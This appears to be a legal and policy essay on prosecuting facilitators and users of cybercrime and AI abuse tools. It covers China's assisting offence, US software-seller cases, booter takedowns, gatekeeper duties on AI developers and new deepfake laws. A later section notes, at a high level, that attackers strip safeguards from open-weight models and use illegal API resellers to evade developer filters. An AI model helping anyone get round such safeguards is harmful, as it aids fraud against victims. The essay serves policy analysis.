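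Zak Coyne, from Huddersfield, built LabHost, which rented out fake versions of bank and delivery websites for a monthly fee. By early 2024 its customers had created more than 40,000 fraudulent pages. Police in several countries shut it down that April and arrested 37 suspects. A year later a court in Manchester sentenced Coyne to eight and a half years in prison for offences that included supplying articles for use in fraud. His sentence was more than four times the maximum under section 3A, which gives prosecutors a strong reason to use the Fraud Act whenever a tool's customers were after money. Sellers of scam software therefore appear in Britain's fraud statistics rather than its hacking statistics.

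### China

Article 287-2 of China's Criminal Law, in force since November 2015, makes it a crime to help people while knowing that they are using information networks to commit crime. The help can be internet access, server hosting, storage, data transmission or other technical support, advertising, or payment services, many of which technology companies routinely sell. The offense applies only in serious circumstances and carries a maximum sentence of three years. Knowledge is the only mental state required, unlike in American accomplice law.

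Courts hardly used the offence at first. Xie (2026), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪“主观明知”认定规则检视*, a Chinese law article on how courts decide what a helper knew, found two published judgments for 2015 and 194 for 2019. One early case involved a company whose owner had supported the operators of an unauthorised copy of an online game although he knew they were breaking the law. In October 2020, the government launched a "card-cutting" campaign against the trade in SIM cards and bank cards, which fraudsters need to make calls and move money. Xie counted 3,402 judgments for 2020, most of them from the last three months, and 23,522 for 2021.

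Chinese courts publish only some of their judgments, and one judgment can cover several defendants, so the number of people prosecuted is much higher than the number of published judgments. Kim Hyunjung of the Asia Business Daily reported that about 130,000 people were prosecuted for assisting cybercrime in 2021, when it was the third most prosecuted offence in China, after dangerous driving and theft. In 2023 prosecutors charged more than 140,000 people with it, nearly three times the 50,000 or so they charged with telecom and online fraud, according to Xinhua's *China prosecutes over 50,000 people for telecom, online fraud in 2023* (2024). For the slightly different category of trading phone and bank cards and helping others move money, Yang (2023) reported a rise from 137 people in 2018 to 130,000 in 2022 in *Prosecutions for telecoms, online fraudsters skyrocket*.

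Few of these people had anything to do with technology. *People who aid fraudsters held liable* (Cao, 2022) summarises a judicial report on about 140,000 people punished for helping between 2017 and 2021. About 55% were aged 18 to 28, and most had supplied bank cards or online payment accounts. Cao describes two food-delivery workers who gave a fraud gang their card details for a share of the money and were each sentenced to nine months. Research by the Supreme People's Court, cited by Xie, found that the great majority of defendants in card cases were "card farmers", people at the bottom of the trade who sell their own cards to dealers.

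Card farmers rarely know what the buyer will do, so prosecutors needed an easier way to prove knowledge. In 2019 China's highest court and national prosecution service listed circumstances from which a judge may infer it, including an abnormal price, attempts to evade investigators, and carrying on after a regulator's warning. Model cases and later guidance added the number of cards, the profit, and the amount of fraud money that passed through the account. Some judges went further and inferred knowledge from a warning notice the defendant signed at the bank, or from an anti-fraud video he scrolled past on his phone.

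Xie read 146 judgments in which the defence and the court argued about whether the defendant knew. In 34 of them, about 23%, the court in effect inferred that the card's owner must have known because the card had received fraud money. A man named Chen, who had lent his account to his cousin's husband without payment, received three months' detention after seven victims sent money to it. Xie blames the loosened rules and police targets. In her fieldwork, she found that forces had to meet quotas for the offence and that officers filled them with card cases.

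On 28 July 2025 the court, the procuratorate and the police ministry retreated, issuing 16 articles of guidance on the offence. According to LexisNexis' *Three Authorities Issue Opinions to Combat Assistance in Cybercrimes* (2025), the guidance aims partly to avoid convictions that rest solely on objective facts, such as the money in the account. China Daily's *Guideline targets cybercrime enablers* (2025) reports that it allows leniency towards minors and students drawn in by dealers, and calls for severity towards the dealers. The guidance also treats the use of deepfakes or other AI to help cybercriminals as an aggravating circumstance. When it was issued, more than 80% of defendants were under 35 and a third were under 25.

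Prosecutions for the offence fell by 61.7% in 2025, according to *最高检:严惩跨境电诈 批捕缅北集中遣返涉诈人员4.8万人* (Cheng, 2026), a report on the procuratorate's annual white paper. If the total for 2024 was no higher than the 140,000 or so of the year before, prosecutors charged at most about 54,000 helpers in 2025. They charged 68,907 people with telecom and online fraud (Shan, 2026), so the fraudsters would have outnumbered the helpers again. Falling crime cannot fully explain the drop for the assisting offence, though Tong Jianming, a senior prosecutor quoted in the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances* (2026), gave it as the reason for that year's overall drop in prosecutions. Fraud prosecutions were higher than in 2023, and the guidance told prosecutors to let more of the small sellers go.

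People who provide technical help are occasionally prosecuted. Xie describes a man who tested software for a fraud group and advertised tools for similar work. Prosecutors used his advertisements, Telegram messages and cryptocurrency payments to establish his guilt. Li (2026), in *Overcriminalization in Cybercrime Governance*, argues from three cases in an official court database that judges have blurred the line between a neutral technical service and culpable help. The 2019 list would in principle apply to a large company, since one of its circumstances is failing to carry out a legal duty to manage a service after someone reports a problem. An AI company that ignored such reports could face an inference of knowledge, but most people who have faced one were selling their bank cards.

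### The United States

American federal law has no direct equivalent of section 3A. The closest offence covers selling devices designed mainly to intercept communications secretly. Hammad Akbar, who sold a phone-spying app called StealthGenie, pleaded guilty to this offence in 2014 and paid a $500,000 fine. For other tools, prosecutors rely on conspiracy and on aiding and abetting, so they have to show that the seller wanted buyers to break the law, and they have often done so with evidence from the sellers themselves.

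Taylor Huddleston wrote NanoCore, a remote-access program that lets one person control another's computer, and sold it on a forum called HackForums. He also ran a licensing service that a younger programmer used to sell a program for recording victims' keystrokes. Huddleston had not broken into anyone's computer, and at first he said he had made NanoCore for budget-conscious IT staff. But in 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and the next year a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

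Colton Grubbs, of Kentucky, similarly marketed LuminosityLink as software for administrators, and sold it for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers. But he and his associates also answered buyers' questions about how to install it without the computer's owner noticing and how to keep antivirus programs from detecting it. He pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

Ruslans Bondars is one of the few people accused of helping cybercriminals who took their case to a jury. He helped run Scan4You from Latvia. Customers uploaded a file to the service and learned which antivirus programs would recognise it as malicious. Legitimate scanners share uploaded files with security companies, but Scan4You promised not to, which made it useful to people testing malware before an attack. One customer used it to test the program that stole about 40 million card numbers from an American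 retailer. In 2018 a jury in Virginia convicted Bondars of conspiracy and of aiding computer intrusion, among other charges, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

The defendants in the cryptocurrency cases are more like AI developers, because they wrote software that many people used lawfully. Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet offered mixing, which combines many users' coins so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. Tornado Cash ran largely as programs on the Ethereum blockchain that its founders could no longer alter. Prosecutors said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $1 billion through it. They charged one founder, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted him on the money-transmitting charge and could not agree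 on the other two.

Before Storm's trial, prosecutors had narrowed that charge to moving money that he knew to be criminal. The jury could therefore convict him without deciding that he wanted North Korea's hackers to succeed. A Dutch court had already gone further in 2024, convicting another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentencing him to five years and four months.

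Samourai Wallet's founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, pleaded guilty to a version of the charge on which the jury convicted Storm. Besides publishing code, they ran the servers that coordinated the mixing, collected the fees, and sought customers who had something to hide, Hill on a dark-web forum. In November 2025 Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison and Hill to four. By then Matthew Galeotti, the Justice Department official who had said that writing code without ill intent is no crime, had also promised not to approve new charges of this kind where the software is truly decentralised and the developer never controls users' money. That promise may protect some cryptocurrency developers, but it would do little for a company that runs its AI model on its own servers.

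In 2018 Congress created a different kind of facilitation offence. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) made it a federal crime to own or run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new offence once in nearly three years. The defendant was Wilhan Martono, whose site CityXGuide had gained advertisers after the government seized Backpage. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to about eight years in prison.

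That single case includes only prosecutions under the new offence. From 2014 to 2020 the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled websites in the same market, using older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. Prosecutors told the auditors that they had succeeded with those charges before, and that courts had yet to interpret the new one. A federal appeals court interpreted it in 2023, in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States*, and held that it covers only conduct that amounts to aiding and abetting prostitution. So the broad word "facilitate" extended liability little beyond people who were already close to being accomplices.

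### Who is charged and who is not

The operators who went to prison mostly offered something that lawful businesses also sell. Evidence of whom they served and how set them apart from those businesses.

| Service and operator | Lawful service that does something similar | Evidence of a criminal purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LuminosityLink (Grubbs) | Remote-support programs such as TeamViewer | Help for buyers who wanted to control computers without the owners noticing |
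| Scan4You (Bondars) | VirusTotal, which checks suspicious files | A promise not to pass uploaded files to security companies |
| iSpoof (Fletcher) | Office phone systems that show the company's main number | Advertising to fraudsters on Telegram, and features for capturing victims' passcodes |
| LabHost (Coyne) | Website builders | Ready-made copies of banks' websites that collected what victims typed |

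Criminals use the lawful services too. Fraudsters who pose as technical support often talk their victims into installing an ordinary remote-support program, and prosecutors do not charge its maker. They also have not charged the makers of Cobalt Strike, which security companies use to simulate attacks and ransomware gangs have used in pirated copies for years. In 2023 its owner, Fortra, went to court alongside Microsoft to have servers running those copies disconnected.

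Germany's Federal Constitutional Court drew this distinction in 2009. Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since 2007, covers programs whose purpose is spying on or intercepting data. A security company's manager and a lecturer who used such programs in his teaching were among those who challenged it. The court declined to hear the complaints because the complainants ran no risk of prosecution. A program that is merely useful to criminals falls outside the section, which applies only if somebody developed or altered the program intending it to be used for crime, and if that intention shows outwardly, for instance in its design or advertising.

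At least one large exception is the case of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, whom French police arrested in August 2024. Investigating judges placed him under formal investigation on suspicion of offences including complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions. Hundreds of millions of people use Telegram for ordinary conversation, but the Paris prosecutor stressed the company's almost total failure to answer requests from the courts, which is a separate complaint from criminals' use of the app. Durov denies wrongdoing, and a formal investigation in France does not mean that a trial has been ordered.

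### Why the makers of general tools are mostly missing

Innocence explains much of why companies that sell software to the general public are rarely prosecuted. Almost everyone who went to prison for writing or running software had left messages, advertisements or design choices that pointed to criminal customers. A company that sells the same product to everyone and bans the offenders it finds usually leaves no such evidence. Innocence cannot be the full explanation, though, because a guilty company can also look innocent until someone reads its internal documents. Backpage's coaching of its advertisers came to light only after investigators obtained its emails.

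In China, prosecutions rose from a few hundred people a year to more than a hundred thousand after judges accepted weaker evidence of what defendants knew, and fell again when the authorities asked for better evidence. Other things changed at the same time, including the police campaign, so the rules of evidence cannot explain the whole rise and fall. The defendants added under the looser rules were people who sold bank cards. A bank card carries its owner's name, and the bank's records show where the money went. To prove what a company knew, an investigator has to find the particular employee who read the particular log. Accepting weaker evidence therefore tends to add low-level defendants.

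Shortages of money and staff have a similar effect. RPC blamed the low British numbers partly on police forces that lack the resources for cyber investigations, and partly on hackers who work from abroad, where police cooperation is uncertain. The American auditors who reviewed FOSTA noted that operators had moved their websites overseas, which made evidence harder to gather. A detective with a few weeks and no foreign partner will pick a suspect who lives nearby and paid in his own name. These obstacles would not explain leaving a large AI company alone, since it has a registered office, a legal department and records in one place. The expense of prosecuting one would come from fighting its lawyers, as the Justice Department found when its case against FedEx collapsed.

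People who distrust corporate power point to that imbalance. In China, for example, the 2025 guidance set out when customers of banks, telecom operators and internet companies should go to prison, while the senior judge who presented it told courts to strengthen supervision where they found weaknesses in those companies. But large companies do plead guilty when prosecutors can bring a charge that is easier to prove than complicity. In October 2024 TD Bank admitted conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate anti-laundering programme, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had admitted a similar failure the year before, in a settlement worth $4.3 billion.

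Both companies had a legal duty to look for criminal customers and report them, so prosecutors could base a case on their failure to do so. General software makers mostly have no such duty. If their influence has kept them out of court, it probably did so earlier, when legislators decided who should have that duty. It is harder to rule out that influence helped Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, after he was prosecuted. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, after Zhao had served four months in prison. Critics pointed to Binance's business ties with the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, and the White House said that the previous administration had pursued Zhao out of hostility to the industry.

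## Whether punishing users and facilitators reduces misuse

Prosecuting more users and facilitators reduces misuse if it stops those convicted from reoffending or deters others. Economists model deterrence by comparing an offender's expected gain from a crime, *g*, with the expected punishment, *p* × *s*, where *p* is the chance of being punished and *s* is the loss if punished. The crime is worth committing to the offender when *g* is larger than *p* × *s*.

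Suppose a fraud brings in £1,000, and the sentence would be as bad for the fraudster as losing £50,000. If he thinks he has a one in ten chance of being punished, the expected punishment is £5,000 and he is deterred, but if he thinks the chance is one in 300, it is about £167 and he commits the fraud. Britain had roughly one prosecution for every 300 reported hacking cases in 2019. That ratio is only a crude guide to any one hacker's risk, since one person may be behind many of the reports and many victims report nothing.

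Offenders seem to care less about the sentence than about the chance of punishment, although doubling either deters equally in the formula. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites a long line of criminological research in which harsh sentences did little to deter crime, and one study of online drug markets in which revenue appeared to rise after high-profile sentencings.

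An offender who lives in a country that will not extradite him has almost no chance of being punished, whatever the maximum sentence in London or New York. An offender without money loses almost nothing from a fine or a compensation order. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews the economic argument that people who cannot pay have too little reason to take care, which is one justification for threatening them with prison. But the police still have to catch them. A worker whom a gang forces to type the prompts can hardly weigh the risk of punishment.

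### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

The new AI offences are too recent for a good test of their effect. The best measured evidence on a similar market concerns booters, websites such as Adam Mudd's Titanium Stresser that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Like sellers of AI scam kits, booter operators supply the technical skill their customers lack.

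Collier and colleagues measured booter attacks using two sources. The first was five years of records, starting in 2014, from decoy machines. Many booters bounce their traffic off badly configured servers, and the decoys imitate these servers and log the victim's address whenever a booter tries to use them. The second was the running totals of attacks that booters display to attract customers. The researchers then fitted a statistical model (a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that fluctuate a lot) to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. The model allowed for the general upward trend and for the time of year, because attacks rise in school holidays. Where the number of attacks fell well below the model's prediction, they looked for an event that could explain the drop.

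| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man involved in the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the Webstresser booter and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
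| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The percentages come from the model's coefficients. The coefficient for the FBI operation is −0.393. Because the model uses logarithms, the number of attacks was e^−0.393, or about 0.68, times what it would otherwise have been. The researchers found the drops before matching them to events, which probably makes the police operations look slightly more effective than they were.

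Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect. Other disruption was going on at the time of the Mirai sentencing, so the Mirai row is weaker evidence for tough courts than it looks. After the vDOS sentencing, attacks fell on France and Russia but not significantly on the United States. The press covered Mudd's two-year sentence widely, but no significant drop followed, so it is not in the table.

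The effects did not follow location as neatly as the formula would suggest. The Webstresser arrests had no significant effect on attacks on Russian targets. The researchers connect this with Russia's attitude to extradition, assuming that attackers mostly choose victims in their own country. But the fall in Britain was not significant either, and the researchers estimate that attacks on Russian targets fell by a third after the FBI's operation later that year. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after the Webstresser arrests, presumably as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the investigation.

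*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then working. American prosecutors charged six people. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and in May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the targets, so they had no obvious reason to play down the results.

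The study used four sets of attack data, two from networks of decoys, one from alerts sent by the customers of a network security company, and one from the booters' own totals. According to the paper's summary, attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave of takedowns. The coefficients of its model, which adjusts for season and trend, imply a wider range, from 13% in the booters' own totals to 43% in one of the decoy networks. The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Even this temporary drop may overstate the effect of the takedowns, because two of the four data sets also show a significant dip at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

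Just over half of the booters seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in the second wave came back, and that wave had no clear effect on attacks. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, so customers must have found other sellers or other methods. The two largest booters by their own figures, which together accounted for more than half of the attacks, survived both waves. In 2018 the FBI had closed two of the three main booters, which may be why that much smaller operation reduced attacks for ten weeks.

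The police had some lasting effect on attitudes. Vu and colleagues found that hackers on HackForums feared arrest more than they had five years earlier, and that few still believed booters were legal. Twenty-three of the seized booters never returned. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the fake sites were part of this effort, since a customer who suspects that the next booter belongs to the police has a reason not to sign up.

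One of the cheapest measures was an advertising campaign that punished no one. From December 2017 to June 2018 the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones grew faster than before, and British growth resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues doubt that the campaign worked by making customers reconsider their chances of being caught. They think many newcomers had not known that they would be committing a crime. The same might be true of a teenager about to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate, but a romance scammer already knows that fraud is illegal.

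### Duties on whoever can prevent the harm

The longest-lasting fall in the Cambridge data followed an FBI agent's telephone call to the owner of HackForums, who then closed the section where booters advertised. He didn't run any of the booters, but he controlled the place where customers found them.

Economists of law have an explanation for why this works. They argue that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, applied the idea to people whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs, such as the accountant who signs off a fraudulent company's books. He called them gatekeepers, because they can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate, and he asked when the law should make them liable if they don't refuse. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions:

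- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
- The gatekeeper's own incentives to prevent it are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

The evidence on booters suggests that large-scale online fraud from abroad meets the condition about penalties. Developers have mixed incentives to detect misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI look for criminal customers without waiting for a court order, partly to protect their reputations. But fraud victims bear the losses, and a developer that cuts its monitoring budget keeps the savings. The developer of a hosted model can probably afford detection, because software can scan the conversations on its servers.

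The condition about reliable prevention is the hardest to satisfy. In his 1998 review, Kraakman wrote that, for deliberate wrongdoing, a gatekeeper's usefulness depends largely on how easily offenders can find someone else to deal with. One of the few measurements of this comes from booters. After PayPal closed accounts linked to them, researchers who examined vDOS's leaked database found that only 11% of the customers who had been paying by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, the obvious way to keep using the service. Some of the others may have gone to rival booters, and vDOS probably still made a profit until its operators were arrested.

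Kraakman distinguished several roles a gatekeeper can play. A whistleblower reports offenders to the authorities, a bouncer turns them away, and a chaperone watches a continuing relationship and steps in when necessary. A developer could play all three roles by referring accounts to the police, banning them, and using a filter to refuse individual requests.

The form of liability affects how closely a gatekeeper monitors for wrongdoing. In 1991 an American court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. Four years later another court held its competitor Prodigy to a publisher's liability for users' posts because it screened its message boards. Together the rulings gave online services a reason not to monitor. Congress removed that incentive in 1996, but it could return for AI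 developers if the law made them liable for whatever they happened to know about. One remedy, described in Kraakman's review, is to hold a company liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor, which protects a company that looks carefully but misses something.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability for corporate wrongdoing is justified only if adding it deters more cost-effectively than relying on the liability of individuals and firms, which is very hard to show. That is a fair standard, but supporters of new offences for users have not met it either. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on companies that regulators require to police other companies, describes such arrangements as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme gives private firms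 unaccountable power.

### What developers block, miss and cannot control

A developer that pays a penalty for every fraud it misses, but loses only a subscription when it turns away an honest customer, will turn away too many honest customers. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that strict liability for online intermediaries would overdeter in this way. Kraakman also counted harm to innocent third parties against any gatekeeping scheme. With AI, many of those third parties would be security testers, whose requests look much like an attacker's.

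Developers also know less about their customers than Kraakman's accountants know about their clients. An accountant sees a client's business for years and knows the rules that apply to it. A request to a model for tender messages in the voice of an oil-rig engineer could come from a novelist or a scammer. A careful offender can also divide the work among several models, as the Chinese dating-app studio did. Misuse is easier to recognize when the developer can see a whole account, since the studio's instructions to hide the automation were much more revealing than any single message.

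Open-weight models are a more basic limit. Someone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer, where the developer can't monitor its use or refuse requests. The developer's control ends at release, so any duty has to apply to training and the decision to release. Zittrain described a similar problem in 2006, when file-sharing programs were starting to work without a central service that a court could shut down. He predicted that pressure would move to software developers, and that people might ask them to write programs they could recall or modify after users had obtained them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who already have copies.

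Attackers are now using this route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, described the trend in November 2026. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in and that security testers originally used on their own clients. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. It attributed their low cost largely to the spread of these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission.

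The NCSC statement does not show that filters drove these attackers to open models, since they may have chosen them for the price, and Martin does not report how many used open models and how many used resellers. Developers cannot control how people use an open model after its release. A reseller's customers still use the developer's servers, so filters apply to their requests, but bans achieve little when the reseller keeps switching accounts. Prosecutors can charge the reseller if they can reach him, and a conviction would make the developer's bans more effective.

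The agency added that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that none of the weaknesses were new. If the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, some of the duty for such break-ins belongs to the organisations that leave their systems open. The argument is much weaker for romance fraud, which exploits the victim's loneliness.

### A worked example

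To illustrate how these effects combine, suppose criminals attempt 10,000 frauds a year using hosted AI models, and each attempt costs a victim £1,000 unless something prevents it. If nobody does anything, the harm is £10 million.

Suppose the government makes it a crime to use AI for fraud, and this deters 10% of 10,000 attempts. The other 9,000 go ahead and cause £9 million of harm.

Suppose instead that developers must filter hosted models, and the filters block 80% of attempts on those models. The offenders behind 30% of the attempts respond by moving to open-weight models, where all 3,000 of their attempts succeed. Of the 7,000 attempts that remain on hosted models, 1,400 succeed. The total is 4,400 successful frauds and £4.4 million of harm.

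With both measures, the offence deters 10% of the frauds that would have got past the filter or gone round it, leaving 3,960 frauds and £3.96 million of harm. The offence prevents £440,000 of harm, compared with £1 million on its own, because the filter already stops many of the frauds the offence would have deterred.

The result depends heavily on how many offenders move. If the share that moves is *m*, the harm with the filter alone is £10 million × (0.2 + 0.8*m*).

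| Share of attempts that move to open-weight models | Harm with the filter alone | Harm with both measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £2.0m | £1.80m |
| 30% | £4.4m | £3.96m |
| 60% | £6.8m | £6.12m |
| 90% | £9.2m | £8.28m |

Above 87.5%, the filter alone does worse than the user offence alone. The true share probably differs between crimes. A casual offender who wants one fake picture may give up when an app refuses, as most of vDOS's PayPal customers seem to have done when paying became inconvenient. A group that already runs its own attack software can switch models in an afternoon, so a filter on hosted models would do much less to stop the attackers the NCSC described.

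The assumption that the offence deters 10% of attempts is generous compared with evidence from the booter market. The FBI's 2018 operation cut attacks by 32% for ten weeks, which averages about 6% over a year, even though it removed sellers as well as frightening customers. To match the filter when 30% of attempts move elsewhere, the offence would have to deter 56% of attempts throughout the year.

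A developer's monitoring can also help the police. If developers referred the offenders they caught, the chance of punishment would rise, and the offence might deter 20% of those still using hosted models. Assuming 30% of offenders move to open-weight models, this would reduce the harm from £3.96 million to £3.82 million. The reduction is small because most of the remaining frauds run on open-weight models, for which the developer has no logs to hand over.

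These figures leave out the harm to honest users whom the filter blocks by mistake. If 30% of attempts move elsewhere, the filter alone prevents £5.6 million of harm. If it also wrongly refused 10,000 lawful requests, each refusal would have to cost £560 on average to cancel that benefit. A novelist who has to reword a scam scene loses far less than that, but a hospital's security team could lose far more if a refusal keeps it from testing a weakness before an attacker finds it.

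## New crimes for using and supplying AI abuse tools

The user offence in that example was hypothetical. Legislatures have had little need for one, because fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. They have concentrated on sexual images, where older laws left gaps. Until February 2026, for example, a man in England who made a sexual deepfake of a colleague and showed it to nobody usually committed no offence. Britain, the United States and South Korea have all created new crimes for users, and Britain has also created crimes for people who make and supply the tools.

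### Making, requesting and publishing fake images

The British offence is in section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Parliament added it in 2025, and ministers brought it into force on 6 February 2026 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). It covers creating a "purported intimate image", a fake image that looks like a photograph or film of a real adult in an intimate state, such as naked. A prosecutor must prove that the accused created the image intentionally, without the consent of the person shown and without reasonably believing that the person consented. It does not matter why the accused made the image or whether anyone else saw it.

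Section 66F covers asking for such an image. According to *Sharing images without consent*, a guide by the law firm Richard Nelson LLP, the request can be public or private, and the offence is complete even if nobody makes the image. Someone with a reasonable excuse has a defence but must prove it. The wording fits people who commission deepfakes from strangers on forums, and it may also cover requests to chatbots. A user who publicly asks a chatbot to undress a woman in a photograph, as many people asked Grok to do, arguably commits the creating offence if the model complies and the requesting offence if it refuses. Only magistrates' courts try these two offences, and the sentences are short.

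A conviction may not end the harm to the victim. In a House of Lords debate on 2 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Baroness Owen cited a journalist's research into image-abuse offences prosecuted in magistrates' courts in England and Wales. Of 98 offences over six months, only three led to orders depriving the offender of property. One victim's abuser kept his images of her after the Crown Court sentenced him. The Lords voted for compulsory deletion against the government's wishes, but the final Act lets courts order deletion.

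In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a child.

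The American Act makes it a crime to publish a forgery or threaten to publish one. Someone who makes a forgery of an adult and keeps it commits no offence under the Act, and neither does the company that sold him the app. The Act's duty on companies, in force since May 2026, applies mainly to platforms that host material from the public. They must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't comply. A company that only runs an image model and returns each picture to the person who asked for it is probably not such a platform.

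In April 2026 a man from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to publishing digital forgeries, among other charges. Prosecutors believed this was the first conviction under the Act. Stalking law already covered part of what he did, so his case is limited evidence of what the new crime adds.

South Korea has moved furthest against users. Its law used to require proof that the maker of a sexual deepfake meant to distribute it. In autumn 2024, after newspapers exposed Telegram channels where students traded fake images of classmates and teachers, the National Assembly removed that requirement and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing such images from five years to seven. It also made possessing, buying or watching them a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

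South Korean police caught 682 people for deepfake sex crimes in 2024, of whom 548 (80%) were teenagers. More than a hundred were under 14, too young for criminal punishment. In the twelve months to October 2025 the police recorded 1,553 deepfake cases, and about 62% of the suspects were teenagers and 30% were in their twenties. The rise does not show whether the law worked, because the police were running a special campaign and the new offences gave them more conduct to record. The suspects' ages matter more for deterrence, because a 15-year-old is easy to trace and, like many of the gamers who rented booters, may not know the law. The people who built the Telegram bots were harder to reach.

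### Section 99 and tools for making images of adults

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force in England and Wales since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer anything "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Programs, electronic information and services all count, so the offence covers websites as well as downloads. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), sent by two ministers to an opposition peer, mentions apps, websites, AI models and bots. The ministers wanted to target the people and companies who design, supply and profit from the tools rather than the people who use them.

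The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused made, adapted, supplied or offered the thing, and that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the accused did so for use as a generator. What the accused believed is not part of the test, so a developer who sincerely thought his undressing app was a harmless toy is guilty if a reasonable person would consider that he made it for use as a generator. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, by contrast, depends on what the seller intended or believed.

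The accused then has a defence if he can prove that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. He only has to show that this is more likely than not, but normally the prosecution must disprove a defence once the accused has raised it. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *European Convention on Human Rights Sixth Supplementary Memorandum* (2026) describes section 99 as a strict liability offence with a reverse burden of proof. The departments argued that this is fair because the supplier knows what precautions it took, and that prosecutions would be much harder if prosecutors had to prove the absence of precautions.

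A defendant could challenge the reverse burden under human rights law. English judges have sometimes interpreted such clauses as requiring the accused only to produce some evidence, which the prosecution must then disprove. If they did the same here, developers would be better protected than the wording suggests.

A tool for images of consenting adults also falls within the offence. Hanson and Levitt wrote that the offence applies whether or not people use the tool with consent. Levitt also told the Lords that generating such images need not be the tool's primary purpose (Parallel Parliament). The supplier of a service for consenting couples would therefore have to rely on the defence, perhaps by checking that everyone in an uploaded photograph had agreed. The treaties on hacking tools are narrower, since they cover only programs designed or adapted "primarily" for crime.

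During the same debate the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron criticised the bill's emphasis on intention. Levitt replied that governments do not create crimes for accidental acts, and that strict liability offences are unpopular in criminal law. Yet her department's memorandum on the amendments under debate had described section 99 as strict liability. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because a supplier cannot easily be convicted by accident when a jury must first agree that the product was for making intimate images. Once the jury agrees on that, carelessness about the product's safeguards can be enough to convict.

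The maximum sentence is three years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Anyone sentenced to a year or more also has to register as a sex offender. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it or connived at it is guilty too. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) notes that under the same 2026 Act, any crime by a senior manager can make the company guilty, whereas the 2023 reform covered only economic crimes.

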